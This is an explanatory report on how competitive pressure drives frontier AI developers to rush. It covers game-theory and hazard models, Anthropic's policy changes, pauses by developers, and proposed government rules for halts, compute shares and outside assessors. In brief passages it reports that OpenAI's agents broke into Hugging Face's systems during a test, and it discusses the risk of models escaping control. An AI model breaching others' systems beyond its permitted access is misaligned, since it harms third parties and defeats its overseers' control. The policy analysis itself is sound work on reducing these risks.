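# Government verification, monitoring and staged release as responses to competitive pressure in frontier AI development

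## Why do competing AI developers rush?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial-intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Training takes compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. It starts with pretraining, a long first run on a very large body of data, and continues with further rounds that shape how the model behaves. The developer can then release the finished model to customers or use it internally. Internal use often comes first, so a model may already be speeding up work on its successor before anyone outside the company can buy it. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios'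 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

These companies compete to be first, and each bears only part of the risk its haste creates. If a model helps criminals break into computer networks, or escapes its developer's control, most of the people it harms will have no stake in the company. The hazard externality is the risk that a developer's haste creates for other people. Governments have three tools that might weaken the incentive to rush. Verification means checking whether a developer's specific claim is true, or whether the developer is complying with a legal limit. Monitoring means observing a developer's systems and conduct over time. Mandatory staged release opens a model to wider groups of users in steps, each dependent on evidence from the step before. Liability insurance is a rival approach that works through price.

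Haste can mean too little safety effort (the care a developer takes at a given speed) or too fast a pace (how quickly it advances capability). A developer can change either one alone, for example by doubling its testing staff while keeping its schedule, or by postponing a training run without using the extra time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same distinction, arguing that investment in preventing risk is no longer enough and that capability itself must advance more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

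### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why a company that would prefer to be careful still rushes. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to rush or wait until their safety work is done, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one rushes, it gets 12, because being first brings customers and investors, and the other gets 2. If both rush, neither gains a lead, the risk remains, and each gets 5. These numbers are illustrative. The table gives A's payoff first.

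| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by waiting and 12 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by waiting and 5 by rushing. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 5 each, although both would have got 10 if they had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI companies' position in July 2026.

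A government could fine developers that rush. If the fine is F and the probability of detection is p, the expected fine is pF. Rushing against a rival that waits then brings 12 − pF, which is worse than the 10 from waiting once pF exceeds 2. Rushing against a rival that also rushes brings 5 − pF, which is worse than the 2 from waiting only once pF exceeds 3. Waiting is therefore dominant only if pF exceeds 3. A regulator that catches half of all violations needs a fine above 6, and one that catches a tenth of them needs a fine above 30, which is three times what a developer earns when both wait. The threshold of 3 is also the competitive pressure in this game, meaning the loss a developer expects if it slows down while its rival does not. If the expected fine is between 2 and 3, each developer will wait if it expects the other to wait and rush if it expects the other to rush.

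The incentives also change if there is no fine but the payoff from rushing alone falls from 12 to 8, perhaps because the developer cannot sell its model widely for some months, or because it would bear more of the cost of an accident. A then does better by waiting if B waits (10 against 8), but still does better by rushing if B rushes (5 against 2). Both waiting and both rushing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer believes about the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

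If A believes that B will wait with probability q, A's expected payoff is 10q + 2(1 − q) from waiting and 8q + 5(1 − q) from rushing, so waiting is better once q exceeds 0.6. If each developer can see that the other is waiting while there is still time to respond, q is close to 1 and neither has a reason to rush. Verification can therefore be enough without any penalty. In the original game, where rushing while B waits brings A 12 instead of 8, waiting would be better only if q exceeded 3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, A would rush even if it were certain that B would wait.

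The incentive to rush may weaken when developers face the same choice repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that once all parties trust the same risk assessments, the contest resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the sides might gradually de-escalate. Under the payoffs above, a developer that breaks a truce gains 2 once, but loses 5 in every later round if its rival responds by rushing for good. It therefore does at least as well by keeping the truce if each round has at least a 2 in 7 chance of being followed by another. This holds only if the rival notices the breach and there is a next round. If breaking the truce gave a developer a permanent lead, it would have nothing to lose. AI Futures Project calls such an arrangement very fragile because a single defector could set everyone racing again.

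So a government needs to know which game the developers are in. If rushing alone yields 12, inspectors with no power to punish will leave an honest developer exposed to a rival that cheats. If it yields 8, a government that insists on heavy penalties may spend years legislating when credible inspection could have solved the problem sooner. Being first may also become more valuable if AI systems come to do more of the work of building their successors, and developers could then move from the assurance game to the dilemma. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn are among the economists who have built fuller models of such contests. UChicago Harris has described their working paper on firms racing towards human-level AI.

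### Four ways to weaken the incentive

A policy can set a common rule, meaning one limit that applies to every competitor at the same time. The rule aims to leave only the outcomes in which all developers do the same thing, so that they choose between 10 and 5 and none risks being left with 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can still gain an extra 2 by cheating, so the rule needs some means of enforcement.

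In principle the companies could write such a rule themselves, but competition law makes that risky because rivals that agree to delay products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the companies that working with competitors would attract regulators' attention, and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance on what the law permits. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

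Another route is to raise q by showing each developer that its rivals comply. In a single round, this is enough to prevent rushing if the payoff from rushing alone is 8, but it does not help if that payoff is 12. Amodei favours doing this through embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose access to a company's systems and staff is close to an employee's. AI Futures Project thinks companies are unlikely to share risk information voluntarily, because doing so is not in their competitive interest.

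A policy can also reduce the reward for being first. If a law delays the general sale of a new model for some months, the developer that finishes first earns less from its lead. If that payoff falls from 12 to below 10, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which verification starts to work. Or a policy can charge the developer for the risk it adds, through a tax, damages after an accident or an insurance premium. If every rush incurs the charge, waiting becomes dominant once the charge exceeds 3, the same threshold as for the expected fine.

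Not all of these approaches slow development. A developer that must pay for the risks it creates can reduce what it owes by testing more thoroughly while moving at the same speed. A cap on training compute slows development whether or not developers become more careful. A delay to public sale may not restrict internal use, in which case the developer can continue its research in the meantime.

### Evidence of the pressure

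Anthropic is the clearest documented case. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that under the old version, Anthropic would stop training past a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new version allows more flexible responses and adds published roadmaps and risk reports.

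Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause in a policy passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also separated its recommendations for the whole industry from its commitments to act alone, and added an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, still included that appendix.

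Commentators disagree about how much of a reversal this was. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change and points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, answers in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made it harder to build trust later, both between companies and with governments. He also thinks competitive pressure alone is too simple an explanation for the change. Anthropic had also found that its policy had not produced agreement about how much risk its models posed, and that governments were slow to act.

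Kaplan's remark fits both games equally well. It compares 5 with 2, the two payoffs open to a developer whose rival is already rushing, and those are the same whether rushing alone pays 12 or 8. The games differ in how Anthropic would behave if it knew that its rivals were waiting, and the revision contains no evidence about that. The revision is good evidence that the pressure was strong enough to undo a written promise, but it does not show whether the date of any training run changed.

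The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", is broader evidence of competitive pressure. More than 1,200 people at the leading companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown if one became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the letter's statement that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

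The signatories have an inside view and come from competing companies, so their agreement is some evidence. Still, a developer in either game would be glad to sign. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers prefer 10 each to 5 each, but each would do better still by rushing while the other slows down. One therefore cannot tell from a signature whether the signer's company would keep to a slowdown that it could profit from breaking.

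Amodei followed in September with an essay arguing that commercial incentives were driving a "race to the bottom" that could make the risks more acute. He gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. His plan has three steps. First, each company would admit embedded assessors, which Anthropic promised to do at once whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He argued that companies can gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage if they coordinate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes a passage in which he also expected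 voluntary standard-setting to go better with assessors to check on it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is real and produces bad outcomes, but observes that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection has force because a slowdown that holds everybody in place suits the leader best, so the leader's enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the companies behind it see their payoffs. Altman nevertheless backed the proposal and promised that OpenAI would admit assessors too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it with a large reservation. He thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

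### Pauses that nobody ordered

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally paused at least some of their training, which neither would have done if rushing were always the dominant strategy. Axios reported at the end of July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, on 31 August, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September, after another incident.

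Developers can therefore pause work without a law or a promise from their rivals. The incidents probably changed their incentives. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems expects to bear more of the harm from another failure itself, so rushing becomes less attractive. But these pauses lasted only weeks, covered particular kinds of work, and followed incidents, when stopping protected the company as well as the public. And since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the same summer, neither was clearly waiting while the other continued. The pauses are weak evidence that a company would give up months of a lead as a precaution.

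On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no particular incident had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. It was moving technical staff to security and alignment work in the meantime, so the delay was meant to increase safety work as well as slow development.

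The payoff from waiting alone may be higher than the 2 in the table. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that recruits, and sometimes customers, reward a company for responsible practices, and that competitors then copy them. If such rewards raised the payoff from waiting alone above 5, a developer would wait even while its rival rushed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is unknown how much of the rise was due to the essay. Anthropic had also warned investors in October that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. The delay came at a time of faster development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified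 tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

Tech Trenches raises a harder problem, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It does believe that something moved, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to wait needs to know how long Anthropic is waiting and what work continues meanwhile, and it has only Anthropic's word for both. Assessors inside the company could supply this information. Anthropic has begun to admit them, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), reports that neither it nor OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

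## How much would a rule that binds everyone slow the race?

A developer deciding whether to wait has to guess what its rivals are doing, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information can intensify the race. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

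A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting precaution by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full precaution if that figure exceeds 1. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. The leader takes precaution Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it gives up nearly all its precautions if it learns that it is barely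 ahead.

With two teams, e (enmity) = 1 and μ (how much skill counts) = 2, the formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. However, when enmity is low and skill counts for little (e and μ both 0.5), knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own (67% against 78%), though knowing neither is still safest, at 50%.

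The harmful information in this model is how close the rivals are, but an inspector could confirm whether a rival has kept a promise without revealing who is ahead. The teams also choose their precautions only once, so none can watch the others and respond. The model describes how much safety effort a race destroys, but it doesn't include time, so a government can't use it to estimate how many months a limit would add.

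### A model with a clock

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how many months competing developers would take to get through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, three racing developers each give 45% to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Their installed compute doubles every six months whatever they do.

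Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and it advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is installed compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research. That productivity is ten times as high at the end as at the start, because more capable models help to build their successors. The square root means that a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace.

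Safety research, meanwhile, builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets covers the danger from running an existing model, which builds up month by month. The second covers the danger from training a more capable model that may behave in unforeseen ways, which builds up with each advance in capability. Knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H. The catastrophe probability, which is the chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control during the period, is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

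A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. Delay reduces risk if the added knowledge lowers risk by more than the extra months raise it.

The arrival date T, in months, follows from the research share. With Gan's baseline values, the equation reduces to

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

At x = 0.5 the right-hand side is 2.83 and T is 18 months. Halving the research share to 25% delays arrival only to 22.1 months, so large delays require very deep cuts. The delay is small partly because of the square root and partly because compute keeps growing, so a slower developer has far more chips when it reaches the later stages.

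### What a month of delay is worth

Each developer in the model has a continuing business and a chance to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys everything for all of them. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. Gan sets the strength of this effect, κ, at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55%, compared with one in three if all three are level.

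Gan then defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. Suppose all three developers are moving at the same speed and one considers arriving a month sooner. It gains 0.25% from receiving its payoff earlier (the monthly discount rate, r) and 2.5% from better odds of the prize, which makes up half of everything at stake. Each developer's models produce a third of the industry's hazard, so arriving a month sooner adds V/3 to the hazard. All three developers bear that risk, but the one speeding up counts only its own loss. It stops speeding up when V/3 equals its total gain of 2.75%, or when V is about 8.3%.

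If one rule delays all three developers equally, nobody's odds of winning change. The only gain from arriving earlier is then the 0.25%, which the industry weighs against the whole of V. The industry would accept another month of delay if it removed at least 0.25% of hazard, while a racing developer would require 8.3%, 33 times as much. For N developers, the thresholds are r for the industry and Nr + κ(N − 1)π for a racing developer, where π is the prize's share of the stakes.

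The table gives the research shares, takeoff periods and catastrophe probabilities that Gan derives from these hurdles.

| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
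| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A common rule would thus stretch 18 months to 69. By then, repeated doubling would have made compute almost 2,900 times what it was at the start, so even a research share of 0.06% would be more than three times what each racing developer used for research on the first day. The result depends on nearly six years of uninterrupted growth in compute, which companies might struggle to pay for if their models were barely improving.

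Milder rules have smaller effects. A common research share of 10% lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52%, and a share of 5% lowers it to 40%. The arrival formula gives takeoff periods of about 28 and 33 months for those shares. The rule with a 12-month ceiling on delay is probably closer to what a legislature would consider, and it leaves the probability of catastrophe near 50%.

### Removing the prize or the externality

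Racing differs from the common rule because developers compete for a prize and because each counts only part of the hazard its own research adds. Gan estimates that if speed no longer affected who wins the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer instead counted the full hazard but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall only to 33%, and the contest would account for the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on which factor is removed first because the two multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including the gain from the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

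So a charge that made each developer pay for the hazard it added to its rivals would leave a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in this example, because the prize would still reward speed. Gan counts only the developers' own potential losses. A charge that also covered harm to the public should lower the risk further.

### One developer slows down, or all take more care

If one developer alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds everyone. Smaller cuts by one developer also achieve between a quarter and a third of what they would if everyone had to make them. By this estimate, Anthropic's decision to delay its next model has some value even if nobody copies it, but most of the possible gain depends on other developers slowing down too.

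In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each developer's continuing business, where N is the number of developers. The threshold is three times with three developers and eight times with four. Below it, rivals speed up. In the baseline, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so rivals respond only to the larger cuts.

Raising safety effort without limiting pace also leaves most of the risk in place. Gan imposes a 25% safety share on every developer, five times the baseline. The racing developers put all their remaining compute into research, and the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research to the same safety share lowers it to 4.1%. Without that rule, the arrival formula gives a takeoff period of about 16 months, compared with 18 in the race with the baseline safety share.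 Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, because the risk is lower, and this cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

On this basis Gan predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and outside audits, will not slow the race. Its signatories can still choose their own pace, and each gains as much as before from going faster. Gan thinks the audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort. Writing the same controls into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own pace.

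The prediction is only as good as the model's assumptions. Developers in the model choose one research share for the whole period, and they cannot make their restraint depend on the results of a rival's audit. They also give up all their customers in the 25% case, because revenue from customers has no value in the model. Real companies need that revenue to buy chips, so they would probably not race quite so hard.

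### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project, whose staff chose them by judgment, and fits κ so that racing developers choose the assumed 50% research share. Only the figures for the common rule and the other alternatives are results of the model. Nobody has measured κ, and the results depend a good deal on it. If arriving early mattered half as much, racing developers would use 8% of their compute for research and take 29 months, with a catastrophe probability of 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would use the maximum of 95% and take 15 months.

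A lower estimate of the danger narrows the gap but does not close it. Gan also runs the model with a full-speed catastrophe probability of 25%, which was Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. A common rule then cuts the probability from 25% to 3.8% and the research share to 0.72%, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months under the arrival formula. The contest explains 44% of this smaller gap, averaged over both orders. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed 50%, because discounting and the externality alone would push them past it. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, whereas Gan's figure does.

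The fit also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and developers avoid more danger by moving quickly. This matters because AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. The comparison still works if Gan instead keeps κ at its baseline value. With a nine-month takeoff, racing developers go to 95% research and finish in 7 months, while developers under a common rule take 63. With a 36-month takeoff, the figures are 39 and 84 months.

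The most important assumption is how quickly safety knowledge grows. Gan infers the rate from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a regime capping each company's risk would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40%, and treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. Gan also assumes that knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate at every level of capability, and that half of this growth needs no dedicated compute. If knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only prolong the exposure to risk, and development would not slow under either a race or a common rule. Some safety problems may also be impossible to study until stronger models exist. If so, a long wait at the beginning would be worth less than Gan's constant rate implies.

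Gan's common rule is also not the best one for society. It maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out what customers gain from better AI, which would favour going faster, and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the companies, which would favour going even slower. The model also omits jobs, prices and medical progress. It gives good reason to think that a common rule would slow a race of this kind by years if delay improves safety, but the 69-month figure is not a forecast.

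### Fewer rivals or smaller budgets

A government that cannot set the pace directly might try to change the market. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

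They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This could also explain why executives might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each.

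The same threshold determines whether limits on inputs reduce the danger. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms, they spend part of the extra on safety and the danger falls. Taking resources away from them would slow the race but make its outcome more dangerous. When there are too many firms, extra resources increase the danger, so restrictions reduce it. Dziuda therefore favours combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

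This contradicts Gan less than it may seem to. Gan's rule limits the share of compute that goes to capability research and protects the share that goes to safety. A cap on a company's total compute lets it choose which to cut, and a company under competitive pressure may well cut safety. A compute cap without a minimum for safety research could therefore go wrong in the way Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

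Economists agree less about how the number of rivals affects risk. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same authors, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. In Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams increase the danger unless skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the winner is likely to be highly capable and has less need to take risks. In Gan's model, developers race harder as their number grows if the industry's total hazard stays the same at any given research share. If every new developer brings its own hazard, developers may individually slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five. The case for merging companies to reduce risk is therefore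 weaker than the case for binding the existing ones, and merging them would also concentrate power over the technology.

### When rivals can watch and respond

The developers in these models mostly choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms observe each other's capability and adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds this threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

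A firm that keeps to the threshold gives up 1 − g of speed. If both firms do so, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more, (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, these losses are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh compare the two losses with the "effective hazard", a single rate that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold onwards.

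With an effective hazard below 0.5, the two firms would rather race even if they could agree to slow down. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races throughout, and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and both then resume racing. This small difference is enough to keep the race going, although two level firms that kept to the threshold permanently would earn 0.4 each.

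In the middle range, government may only need to convince each firm that the other will slow down. Below 0.5, the firms have no shared interest in restraint, so a rule would have to override their joint preference for the sake of everyone else. The paper assumes that firms care only about their own lost profits in a disaster, and notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society.

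*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disagrees about the high range. In its model of when to deploy AGI, the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines the timing, so even a very large catastrophe deters nobody. The disagreement depends on whether a developer's own restraint makes it any safer. In Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends on the leading firm, so a leader that pauses lowers the danger for both firms. A developer that expects a rival to take the same risk a month later has much less reason to hold back.

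Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag L. Until then, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of L(1 − g). In the middle range, provided the hazard also stays below the upper limit however far the firms race ahead, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. With the parameters above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, their condition gives a critical lag of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Firms with less fear of a disaster therefore need to discover cheating sooner. An embedded assessor could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an example.

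This differs from the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous, because teams in that model can respond to what they learn only by cutting precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also make their restraint conditional on their rival's, which requires them to see it. Gan describes an extreme case in which openness ends the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would raise a hazard that it bore in full. Developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too, which Gan's model ignores.

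A little experimental evidence exists on how players behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in short races, players' willingness to take unsafe steps depended on their opponent's behaviour, their own position and what happened in the first round. This fits the idea that players rush in response to each other. But the findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance, and players risked only their own payoff, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a danger they share.

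### Where the models agree

In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, a common rule would work because part of what a developer gains by speeding up is taken from its rivals. In Gan's model this part is the contest for the prize, which accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the racing developer's 8.3% hurdle. In Fudenberg and Koh's it is β, the rate at which one firm's progress reduces the other's profit, which accounts for the entire gap between the two limits. When all developers slow down together, none loses customers to a rival, so they will accept a delay as a group that each would refuse alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can benefit from credible commitments to go slower. Of these models, only Gan's measures the effect in months.

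Under a common rule, the temptation to cheat depends on how long an advance would stay secret. By Gan's formula for the contest, a one-month hidden lead raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 35%, and a one-year hidden lead raises it to 55%.

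## How could a government limit the pace of development and check compliance?

A common rule can bind companies only if someone outside them can measure what it limits. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, whose judgments supply most of the inputs to Gan's model, proposed four rules that the US government could impose on domestic developers. They are a temporary halt, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models in AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. The group would start with the halt, which needs the least preparation, and work towards the risk ceiling, which needs the most. In between, it would choose either the minimum shares or the ban on using the newest models.

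Its staff are confident that strict limits should apply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all of them favour trying a milder version now.

### A temporary halt

During a halt, each developer would use its chips only to serve outside customers and leave any surplus idle. Auditors would only need to check that no chips were training or improving a model, so they would not have to judge the purpose of any research. A developer could still partly get around the halt by generating training data early and storing it, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

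A halt of this kind also stops most safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that safety knowledge would grow at half its usual rate, since staff can still learn from the models in use. If developers moved their research chips to safety work instead, safety knowledge would grow at 2.16 times the usual rate, but auditors would have to distinguish safety research from the research being halted.

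Chips also keep accumulating during a halt, so a developer makes up much of the lost time afterwards. By Gan's formula, a 12-month halt at the start of an 18-month takeoff period delays the end of that period by only about five months. A late halt may do harm, because the models already in use remain dangerous during it. If development then resumes at its old pace, a halt that begins after month 14.8 adds more danger than the knowledge gained during it removes. These limits support AI Futures Project's view of the halt as a stopgap until another rule is ready.

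### Minimum shares of compute

A government could require developers to devote minimum shares of their compute to other work, which would let capability research continue on a small scale. In AI Futures Project's example, a developer must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research will also advance capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would.

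The table gives a worked example for a developer with 100,000 chips. The full-speed column uses Gan's baseline shares, and the last row applies the arrival formula from Gan's race model.

| | Full speed | Minimum shares, no leak | Minimum shares, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 45,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Chips for safety research | 5,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Chips for capability research | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000, plus gains worth another 5,000 |
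| Takeoff period | 18 months | 33 months | 28 months |

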